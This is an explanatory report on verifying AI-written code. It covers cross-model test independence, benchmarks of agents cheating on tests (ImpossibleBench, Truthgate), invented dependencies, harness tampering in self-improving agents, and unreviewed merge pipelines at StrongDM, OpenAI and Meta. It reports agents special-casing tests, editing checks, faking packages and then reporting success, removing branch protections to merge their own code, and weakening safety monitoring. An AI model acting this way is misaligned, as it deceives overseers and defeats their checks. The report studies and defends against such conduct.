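Writing tests before the code takes the least effort of these options, but it may help less in practice than the rise from 14 to 25 percent suggests. Konstantinou and colleagues used the tests on code that a model had written without seeing them. In ordinary test-first work, the agent writes its code to satisfy the tests, so if it misread the request when it wrote the tests, it repeats the mistake in the code and the tests still pass. A team can keep the tests more independent of the code by writing each in a separate conversation that starts from the original request.

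Tests from a specification work best if the specification existed before the code. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because they had no human-written specifications for comparison. Their approach is useful for older code that lacks documentation, and it needs only one more request to the model. On correct code, it worked about as well as the ordinary approach, with similar coverage and only slightly more false alarms, so a team can use it without knowing which methods in the code are faulty.

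Using another model restores part of the missing independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's test with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average, or 0.9 if each fails 3 tests out of 10. About two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this. The overlap was even larger on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

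The researchers also combined the outputs of several programs by majority vote. With five programs, this raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. These results support paddo's suspicion that copies of one model share blind spots, and suggest that telling a model to act as a sceptical tester will help less than using a different model.

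The study concerns programs rather than tests, but an expected answer in a test is much like the output of a second program. Its problems also had precise specifications, so it leaves out cases where two models misread a vague request in the same way. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped much less than those by pairs of weaker models. A company could measure this overlap for its own code by giving two models a set of past faults and counting how many of the faults the first misses are also missed by the second. The second model should not see the code when it writes the tests, since the Java experiment shows that faulty code can mislead even a model that didn't write it.

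Expected answers from a person are the most independent of the agent, but neither test-writing experiment measures how much better they are. Both used only faults that existing tests could detect. In Defects4J, people wrote those tests, so human testers would automatically get a perfect score. People also share misconceptions with each other, as the 27 students did, and probably with models trained on human code.

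A person can work out the expected results for a few tests and leave everything else to the agent. For the discount rule, the shop's accountant could calculate the correct total for five orders, including one of exactly $100 and one with a coupon. The accountant's figures come from the shop's rules, so the agent can't affect them by misreading the request. Expected results can also come from published tables, past invoices or the output of an older program that the team trusts.

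Tests can also check a relationship between answers, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in each case. A test of the string method could require that the result stay the same after both texts are converted to ordinary Strings. The faulty version would fail this test because it treats the two copies of "abc" as unequal before the conversion and equal after it. Agents rarely write checks that allow more than one exact answer. In the files that Chen and colleagues analysed, checks for a range, an approximate value or an expected error made up only 4 to 9 percent of each model's assertions. A person could choose a few relationships that must always hold and let the agent generate thousands of inputs to test them. If the agent chooses the relationships after reading faulty code, it may pick ones that the faulty code satisfies.

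The accountant's five orders are much less useful as tests if the agent can read them, because code that handles only those five orders would pass. A team can keep them as held-out tests, as some working pipelines do with whole customer scenarios. When a test fails, the team should tell the agent which rule its code broke but not the exact order and total, or the agent will gradually learn the answers from the failures.

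## Agents that alter the checks they must pass

An agent usually writes a misguided test by mistake, because it misread the request or trusted faulty code. An agent cheats when, given the requirement and a failing check, it makes the check pass without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Researchers usually judge cheating by what the agent did, because its motive is hard to establish.

Suppose a shop's test expects an order of $150 to cost $135 after the discount, but the new code charges $150. The agent could change the expected result to $150. It could make CI skip the test. Or it could write code that charges $135 for an order of exactly $150, without fixing the discount for other orders. In all three cases CI passes, but a customer who spends $160 still pays full price, and this causes no error that a canary would record.

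### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Cheating is hard to count in ordinary projects because somebody has to read each passing change to find out how it passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks whose tests contradict the specification. It adapts these tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark whose tasks each need only one function.

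The researchers altered each task in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, for example, the test now requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added the wrong one beside it. They instructed agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore reveals a violation. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also ran the original human fix against the altered tests and discarded tasks where it passed.

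In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the rates are history. The conditions that changed them are still useful to know:

- **Wording.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent. On SWE-bench, they reduced it only from 66 to 54 percent.
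- **Repeated attempts.** Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average success rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent.
- **A way to stop.** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.
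- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Read-only tests avoided that cost and prevented edits, but agents could still fit their code to the tests.

Impossible tasks also occur in real work, for example when a misguided test blocks a repair and the agent has to pass every test.

### Cheating and disclosure in Truthgate

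*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reused the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026 with three newer models from Anthropic. Each agent worked in a container (an isolated environment) without network access, where it could read and change everything, including the visible tests. After the container stopped, a program outside it copied the agent's files and reran those tests in a fresh container. It also ran the original, correct tests, which the agent never saw. A separate program signed a record of every command so that later changes to the record would be detectable. The verdict did not depend on the agent's account of its work.

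Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22 percent), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120, so cheating did not rise or fall steadily with model strength. All the passes were on one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43 percent, and in each case the model fitted its code to the altered answer. No model passed a conflicting task, because a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests.

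Ghosh collected 55 cases of cheating, counting later runs in which the models knew that a reviewer would check their work. Sonnet and Opus were responsible for 52 of them. In those 52, neither model mentioned the special case while working, mostly because they wrote no visible text. Ghosh then asked each model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Asking for such a report takes a team almost no effort, but an agent might disclose less if its reader can reject the change.

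An AI judge that read the runs identified all 55 cases and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules applied to the signed record caught only 27 cases, because they looked for things like copied test values and missed special cases written another way. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) also found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly. However, the judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on single functions but only 42 to 65 percent in SWE-bench projects. Ghosh's perfect detection rate may therefore not hold for larger changes.

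Adding one sentence to the instructions had a large effect. Ghosh compared Sonnet's results on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved about as many of the unaltered tasks as before, 28 or 29 out of 30. The plain prohibition reduced cheating the most although it mentioned no observer, so the prospect of detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. This did not bring the cheating back, and in the four remaining cases Sonnet did not use the tool to write the special case.

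The sentence has to be there from the start because in 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests. A system that steps in only after repeated failures would have acted too late in those cases.

Ghosh tested these sentences on one model and on small tasks, and further training could weaken their effect. The signed record helps even when instructions fail. In three runs, Sonnet altered a test and then restored it, so the change appeared in the record but not in the final files.

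### Invented dependencies

Agents that prepare software to run can face impossible tasks too. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a company's private server. The honest response was to report that the setup was impossible, but two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually wrote a replacement package that made the tests pass, and then mostly reported success. In a shop's software, for example, a replacement tax library that always returns zero could pass a test that checks only whether an order completes.

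A written rule against replacements helped, but agents still invented the package in most runs. They did so in all 16 runs without the rule, in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in SetupX's instructions, and in 21 of 24 runs with it in the project's documentation, a file many agents never opened. Some agents quoted the rule and then broke it, describing the replacement as part of the expected setup.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test combinations of rules and reporting tools on two models, Qwen3.5-Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with an invented package:

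| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating, and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also bans replacements, without the tool | 14 | 3 |
| A policy that also bans replacements, and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A ban on replacements in the main instructions | 3 | 0 |
| The same ban and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

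The reporting tool had no effect by itself because neither model used it. With only the ban in its instructions, Qwen usually avoided cheating but kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. Adding the tool and ending the run after a report gave Qwen a way to finish honestly. On a control project where setup was possible, the agents succeeded in every run and never filed a false report.

The best combination worked in the existing systems only after further changes. In SetupX, it eliminated invented packages only once Matter provided reporting as a proper tool instead of a text command. In Repo2Run, which reminded its agent after every step to pass the tests, 13 of 16 runs cheated even with the reporting tool. That number fell to zero after Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main instructions. These samples are small, and zero cases in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate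 as high as 17 percent.

### Rates in training and in ordinary work

Training can contribute to cheating because it often rewards a model when its code passes tests. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated review of one model's training attempts, which found tampering with tests in 3.7 percent, tampering with the evaluation program in 8.3 percent, and code fitted to visible tests in 30 percent. These attempts passed less often than average. The developers had already closed some loopholes, which may explain the lower pass rate, but the model may also have tried shortcuts mainly on harder tasks.

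The team then penalised suspicious behaviour during training, such as looking up the published fix. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share that passed without it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The team used the same monitor to penalise the behaviour and to measure it, so these figures could omit cheating that the model had learned to hide. Ghosh cites earlier research in which too much training against a monitor led to hidden cheating.

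Rates on impossible tasks can't be applied directly to ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass honestly. Transluce, a research group, examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). In the public part of the data, an AI judge found that agents had weakened or evaded a check in 1.9 percent of sessions, counting only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. One user accounted for almost half of these cases, so the typical rate may be lower. But many sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions with checks was higher.

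In one case, an agent removed the review and test requirements from a project's main branch, merged its own change, and restored the requirements. The change then deployed automatically. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents twice interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Even a low rate of cheating raises the number of escapes. Let m be the share of faults that the tests miss, and c the share of detected faults for which the agent cheats instead of repairing the code:

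share that escapes = m + (1 − m)c

If the tests miss 20 percent of faults and the agent cheats on 5 percent of those they detect, 24 percent of all faults escape. Better tests reduce the share of faults missed but don't directly affect how often the agent cheats. If the agent cheated on every detected fault, all faults would escape, however good the tests were.

### Weakened checks that persist

Weakening a check is more serious than cheating on one task because it affects every later change. This is a particular risk in self-improving agents, which repeatedly modify their own harness (the program that controls the language model's tools, instructions and evaluation). In each round, the system scores a modified version on some tasks and decides whether to keep it. A modification can raise the score by improving the agent or by altering how the system calculates, records or compares scores.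 For example, it could make the system save a perfect accuracy of 1.0 instead of the measured value.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such edits in published records from five systems. To choose an AI model as the auditor, they inserted tampering edits and similar harmless edits into real changes and tested how well different models told them apart. They chose GPT-5.6 Luna, which was fairly cheap to use, found 75 percent of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones.

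| System | Rounds with at least one suspected case | Average number still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 85% | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 74% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 30% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18% | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, a research system, edits its working files but not its own harness. In HyperAgents and DGM, some suspected cases from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. An inflated score can make a case more likely to persist, because these systems use scores to choose which versions to build on.

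The percentages are uncertain because they come from an AI auditor. If it had a 6.3 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless edit, a round with ten such edits would have a 48 percent chance of at least one false finding. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the test edits, which Wang and colleagues designed to resemble tampering. Their definition also ignores intent, so some cases may be honest mistakes, though a mistake that weakens a check does the same damage as deliberate tampering if it persists.

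A deployment pipeline that agents maintain carries the same risk. If an agent lowers the required test coverage from 80 to 60 percent to release one urgent fix, later changes also need only 60 percent until somebody raises the requirement again.

### Keeping the checks outside the agent's write access

Good instructions cost little and reduce cheating, but the results vary with the model, the wording and the surrounding program. A more dependable control, as with production permissions, is to deny the agent write access to the checks, because this works the same way whatever the agent decides to do. The agent should not be able to write to:

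- existing tests, the data they use, and the list of tests that must run
- the pipeline's definition and every script it calls
- thresholds, such as required coverage, canary alarm limits and bake times
- rollback rules and the record of the last known good version
- the settings that protect all of these, including review requirements

The last item would have stopped the agent that removed its own review requirement. Protecting the test files is of little use if the agent's account can turn off the protection.

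The checks also have to run in a clean environment. The pipeline should take only the agent's proposed source code, restore the protected files from its own copy, build the program and run the checks. Only the pipeline should have the credential that marks a change as passed, so a report or log written by the agent has no effect on the gate.

Matter's experiments show that a new container isn't necessarily clean. Matter tested each agent's final setup in a fresh container, but the setup included the fake package, so the tests still passed. This was deliberate, because a pass revealed the cheating. In a real pipeline, the same test would let the fake package through. The pipeline should therefore reinstall every package from an approved source and require approval for any new package. It should also compare the program's output with the expected answer in a separate process, where the agent's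 code can't interfere.

Write protection doesn't prevent an agent from fitting its code to tests it can read. All the cheating Ghosh counted would have passed read-only tests. Held-out tests are the main defence against this. Hiding every test makes honest work harder, so a team can let the agent read some examples of each rule and hold out others.

An agent can still propose a change to a check, but it should do so in a separate pull request, and someone with authority over the check should approve it. If one request changes both the code and the checks, a reviewer can't tell from a passing result whether the code would have passed the old checks. With separate requests, the pipeline can test the new code against the old checks first.

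### Updating outdated tests

One objection is that agents must be able to update tests, because a correct change often makes old ones fail. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23 percent of commits by agents added or modified test files, compared with 13 percent of other commits. At that rate, a team with 1,000 agent-written changes a day would have 230 that affect tests. If a person spent three minutes approving each one, that would take 11.5 hours a day.

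Most changes that agents make to tests may not need approval in advance. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which agents more often added tests when they changed code, while people more often modified or deleted existing ones. A new test leaves the old checks in place, so the pipeline can usually accept it automatically. The team should label it as unconfirmed until someone checks its expected result, because write protection could make an incorrect test harder to fix. Editing or deleting a confirmed test needs approval.

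Suppose the shop lowers its discount threshold from $200 to $100. In three confirmed tests, the expected prices for orders of $50, $150 and $250 are $50, $150 and $225. The pipeline runs these tests on the new code, and only the $150 test should fail, because that order now costs $135. If the $250 test fails too, the agent has broken something that the owner didn't ask to change. The agent then proposes $135 as the new expected price, and the approver compares that price with the owner's request.

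The pipeline can also run the revised test on the old code, where it should fail because the old code charges $150. If the agent had removed the comparison instead of correcting it, the test would pass on both versions, and the pipeline could reject the edit. Transluce also distinguishes repairing a test from gaming it by whether the test still passes on correct code and fails on faulty code.

This comparison doesn't work for every update. If the agent has only renamed a function, the revised test won't run on the old code. The pipeline can instead compare mutation scores, by checking that the revised test catches as many planted faults in the new code as the old test caught in the old code. Neither method catches a misreading of the request. If the agent thinks the discount is $10 instead of 10 percent, it will propose an expected price of $140, and a test with that price will also fail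 on the old code and pass on the new. The approver therefore has to work from the owner's request, not from the agent's summary of it.

While it waits for approval, the agent needs an honest way to finish, such as reporting that a test contradicts the request. These reports can be reliable. Matter describes an experiment by Francesca Gomez in which agents that reported a defective task diagnosed it accurately 99.4 percent of the time. If an urgent fix cannot wait, a named person can override the outdated test for that one release, and the pipeline can record the override and keep the test in force for later changes.

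## Pipelines that merge agent code without human review: StrongDM and OpenAI

In February 2026, StrongDM and OpenAI each described software for which agents write all the code and people don't have to review it. StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's databases and servers, so mistakes in its code can be serious.

The first argument for relying on gates is that human review takes a lot of time. OpenAI's product grew to about a million lines in five months. At 300 lines an hour, three engineers would need about seven months of full-time work to read that much code once. A review also checks a change only once, while an engineer who spends an hour writing down how a coupon should work creates a check that the pipeline can repeat on every later change. Reviewers also miss faults, as they did with the Claude Code bug. The software researcher Monperrus argues that agents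 can serve every stated purpose of code review at lower cost, and that mandatory human inspection is no longer worthwhile for most routine changes. That is true only if the automated gates catch roughly what a human reviewer would catch.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM's AI team has worked since July 2025, when McCarthy and two other engineers founded it. People specify what the software should do, and agents write, test and revise it. One of the team's rules is "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

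The team began with ordinary tests, but these were not enough because agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function return "true" for any input. If the function checks whether an employee may open a database, it will then approve everyone, and a test that tries only permitted employees will still pass. McCarthy adds that an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code.

StrongDM therefore moved to scenarios, which describe a user's task from beginning to end. For example, a new employee might ask for a finance spreadsheet, receive access once a manager agrees, and lose it on leaving the company. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase as held-out tests, so an agent can't edit the expected result or write a special case for a request it has never read. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026) compares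 this to hiring an outside team of testers. He visited StrongDM in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations.

The scenarios need other companies' services to run against, so StrongDM's agents built imitations of six: Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. Willison says the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that behaves like the service. Simulated employees request access through these imitations. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

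An imitation can be wrong in the same way as the product. Suppose a real login service confirms an employee's removal a minute before it takes effect, and its documentation doesn't mention the delay. The imitation removes people at once, the product relies on that, and every scenario passes. StrongDM has a partial safeguard. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make them fully compatible with the popular client libraries that programs use to communicate with each service. Because people outside StrongDM maintain these libraries, the libraries can expose an agent's misreading of the documentation, but they are less likely to reveal a delay. Running a few scenarios against both the imitation and the real service would reveal such differences and show when the real service has changed.

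### When a model judges the result

Much of StrongDM's software itself uses language models, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team replaced pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs through all scenarios

A language model helps decide which runs pass. McCarthy doesn't say what score a release needs, and an average is a risky gate for security software. A score of 99.5 percent over 1,000 runs leaves five failures, which could be five badly worded messages or five cases where a former employee can still open the database. An access failure like that should block the release regardless of the average.

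The judge's mistakes also affect the score. Let s be the true share of good runs, r the share of good runs that the judge rejects, and f the share of bad runs that it accepts:

measured satisfaction = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)f

If 90 percent of runs are good, a judge that rejects 2 percent of the good runs and accepts half of the bad ones will report a score of 93.2 percent. That is close to the true 90 percent, even though the judge missed half of the failures.

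Hiding a scenario stops an agent from copying it, but if a model wrote the scenario, it may have misunderstood the request in the same way as the agent. McCarthy's article shows a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so models probably draft at least some of them. In the experiments on AI-written tests, models missed most of the faults even when they wrote the tests without seeing the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) makes the same objection to StrongDM's judge, which may share blind spots with the agents it assesses. The remedies for AI-written tests also apply here. For example, the judge could be a different company's model.

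Repeated use weakens a held-out test too. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios "pass (and stay passing)". If the judge has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a faulty version in each round, the chance of at least one wrong pass over 20 rounds is 64 percent. Requiring the scenarios to stay passing removes most of these lucky passes, but it doesn't help if the judge overlooks the same fault every time. A second set of scenarios, which the team runs only before a release and never uses for feedback, would give a less biased result.

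McCarthy gives no failure rate and describes no production failures, and StrongDM doesn't appear to have published either since. Willison visited and saw the system work in demonstrations, but he didn't measure its reliability. He also questions McCarthy's suggestion to spend at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, which he puts at $20,000 a month. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*), but the sale isn't evidence about the quality of the unreviewed code.

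### OpenAI's product built with Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that began as an empty repository in late August 2025. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex and wrote no code themselves. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about ten a day. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing an early version.

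The team relies heavily on mechanical rules about how the code fits together. It divides each area of the product, such as the settings page, into six layers:

types → configuration → data storage → service → runtime → user interface

Code in the user interface can use the service layer, but not the reverse. Functions that every area needs, such as login, enter through a single interface. Linters, programs that check code without running it, block any change that breaks these rules. They also limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem. Lopopolo says that companies usually postpone such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start.

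These rules keep the code orderly but can't verify that it works as intended. To test that, Codex starts a separate copy of the product for each change, operates it through a browser and reads its logs. Codex can also take a bug report, record a video of the failure, write a fix and record a second video of the fix working. An engineer can watch two short videos much faster than they can read the code, but the videos cover only the case in the report.

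Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until all the reviewing agents approve it. Human review is optional, and Codex often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of holding up the change.

Codex also wrote the tests, CI configuration, linters and production dashboard definitions. Lopopolo doesn't say whether agents need permission to change these files. If they don't, a single mistaken edit could weaken a check and keep the dashboard from showing the effect.

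Code quality declined at first because Codex copied poor patterns it found in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down their preferences as rules and had agents search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how such a codebase holds up over years, and warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without similar investment. He writes that the product "breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how many incidents there were, how severe they were or how long they took to fix.

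### When correction costs less than waiting

Lopopolo defends the light gates with an argument about cost: "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Waiting delays the benefit of a change, and a change that waits may conflict with others merged in the meantime. To compare the two costs, let p be the chance that a change is faulty, d the share of faults that a reviewer would catch, h the harm per hour, T the hours until the team has undone the fault, and r the cost of the repair. Then:

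expected cost of skipping review = p × d × (hT + r)

Merging at once is cheaper if this is less than the cost of waiting. Suppose 2 percent of changes are faulty, a reviewer would catch half of the faults, a repair costs $50 and waiting for the review costs $20:

| Situation | Harm per hour | Hours until undone | Expected cost of skipping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool, visible fault | $100 | 1 | $1.50 |
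| Internal tool, rollback takes a day | $100 | 24 | $25 |
| Internal tool, silent fault found after a month | $100 | 720 | $720 |
| Payment service, visible fault | $50,000 | 1 | $500 |

Skipping the review is worthwhile only in the first row. The argument for skipping it therefore holds only when faults are visible, rollback is easy and the blast radius is small, all at once. An internal product with a few hundred users probably meets these conditions most of the time. Lopopolo himself says light gates would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly, presumably because its repairs would be slow too.

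Agents shorten the time it takes to repair a fault, but not necessarily the time before anyone notices it. At ten merges a day, a month-old fault has about 300 later changes merged on top of it. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the rollback. StrongDM's product is poorly suited to fast correction because wrongly granted access may cause no error and a rollback can't recover copied data, so it needs strong gates before release. Amazon responded to the March 2026 outages by requiring more human review for its online shop.

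### Meta's gates that vary with risk

A company can also make the gate depend on the change. Meta does this with a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of calculating it. The older method is a logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns about a dozen facts into a probability, including how many files the change touches, whether those files have caused incidents before, how complex they are and how much experience the author has.

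The newer method uses a language model that Meta trained on its own code and past changes, then trained further on past changes labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The model reads a change's title, the author's test plan and the changed lines. The probability it assigns to "1" is the risk score.

Meta used the score to relax its code freezes over holidays and other sensitive periods. Only changes above a chosen risk level now have to wait. Their authors can reduce the risk, wait for the freeze to end, or ask a manager for an exception. Abreu and colleagues tested both methods on about 181,000 past changes, with 305 incidents:

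| Riskiest share of changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held per incident caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding back a random 5, 10 or 50 percent of changes would, on average, catch the same percentage of incidents. The score is clearly useful by comparison, because the half of changes it rates riskiest contains 88.5 percent of incidents. But most changes held back for a high score are harmless, and the half rated safest still contains 11.5 percent of incidents. A low score justifies a lighter gate, but not removing the canary release.

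Meta held back 16 percent of changes during its winter 2023 freeze and let more than a third of those through after their authors gave a reason. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42 percent more changes landed than in the previous year's freeze, with 52 percent fewer incidents. Other things may have changed in a year, so the risk score may not account for all of the improvement.

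*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, provides firmer evidence on a narrower question. In a randomised trial, some of the riskiest 5 percent of changes were assigned an extra reviewer, and the author of the change saw a warning if they tried to merge without approval. Reviewers commented more and authors revised more. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, though a lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. Reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent.

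### Merging low-risk changes at Meta without a reader

Meta now also uses the score to decide which changes don't need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per merged change more than doubled in a year while changes per developer rose by 51 percent, mostly because of AI agents, so each developer now produces about three times as much code. Meta responded with a system called RADAR.

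Many of the agent-written changes come from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers rarely reverted or rejected them. Each change then goes through three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code involved in financial reporting and other sensitive areas.
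2. The risk score must be low enough. Approved runbooks qualify with the safest 50 percent of changes, and other agents with the safest 20 percent.
3. A language model reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part is safe. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Changes that pass still wait for a set time, during which an engineer can reject them. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge each day, and excludes runbooks with "test" in their names so that agents don't alter the test system unsupervised.

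By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. The changes it merged were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues write that experts examined each incident and apparently found none that a human reviewer would have caught.

These rates mostly don't measure what RADAR contributes, because it selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. In the 2024 test, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, before any other check. RADAR then removes every change that the language model flags as risky. Meta could measure the effect of human review by sending a random sample of qualifying changes to reviewers and comparing the incident rates, but it has not published such a trial. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR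 reduced the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A reduction can't exceed 100%, so they probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

An agent can influence its own risk score. The language model in the 2024 study reads the title and the test plan, and an agent may write both, so a reassuring description could lower the estimated risk of a bad change. The regression counts the author's earlier changes as experience, so an agent that has merged 50,000 trivial edits would appear very experienced. The 60-day record is harder to influence because it depends on what happened after earlier merges.

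Risk scores for code also miss changes that aren't made in code. Meta says that changes to settings cause another large share of its incidents, and it is building separate models for them. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) studies risk scoring at Amazon Prime Video, which has to manage deployments during live events.

### Reasons to keep human review

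Some engineers argue that gates can't replace review because nobody will understand the code when it fails. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, recalls that his team stopped reading its code and, in late 2025, found it easier to rebuild the product from scratch than to repair it. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, reports that the team went about four months without reading the code.

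Horthy thinks this happens because bad architecture takes months or years to cause trouble, so developers can't easily train a model to avoid it or write a quick test for it. He expects current models to have the same problem unless people guide the design. His company sells software for planning work with agents, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His experiment also used models from 2025. OpenAI's team let agents write everything for about as long and reported no such collapse. The team's strictly layered architecture and constant cleanup may explain the difference, but five months is too short to refute Horthy.

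Another objection is that a specification never covers everything. Suppose a shop takes 10 percent off orders of $100 or more, and a customer spends $120 and returns a $40 item. If an agent decides whether the customer keeps the discount, and nobody reads the code or writes a scenario about returns, the owner may never learn that there was a choice. *The next frontier isn't writing code, it's reviewing it* argues that people discover requirements like this while building, so a specification written beforehand can't replace review. Beck, in *Party of One for Code Review*, also wants a check on whether the code does what he intended.

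This objection supports human judgement, but not necessarily reading every line. A team could require the agent to list each decision the request left open and have the owner make those decisions. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents now find defects better than a person reading line by line, but thinks people still have to be responsible for what the code is meant to achieve. Osmani suggests reviewing a 200-line plan before the agent starts instead of 2,000 lines of code afterwards. The plan won't include decisions the agent makes later, so the list of open decisions would still be useful.

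Accountability is harder to automate. Stanford Law School asks who is liable if software like StrongDM's fails because of an error no person saw: the engineers who designed the pipeline, the company that sold the product or the provider of the model. Customers and auditors also have no standard for judging a satisfaction score, and software contracts still use disclaimers from when people wrote the code. Human review doesn't settle liability by itself, and an engineer who approves 50 changes an hour is only nominally accountable. A company could instead make a named person accountable for each pipeline, give that person the authority to stop it, and publish how often its releases fail.

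Osmani would let agents work unattended where checks are easy to run, frequent and hard to pass with bad code. He cites a job Horthy runs each night to fix one known bad pattern and open one small pull request. He would still have a person review changes to logins, billing and interfaces that customers depend on. By that standard, Meta's unused-code runbooks are good candidates for merging without review, while StrongDM's access controls would still need human review.
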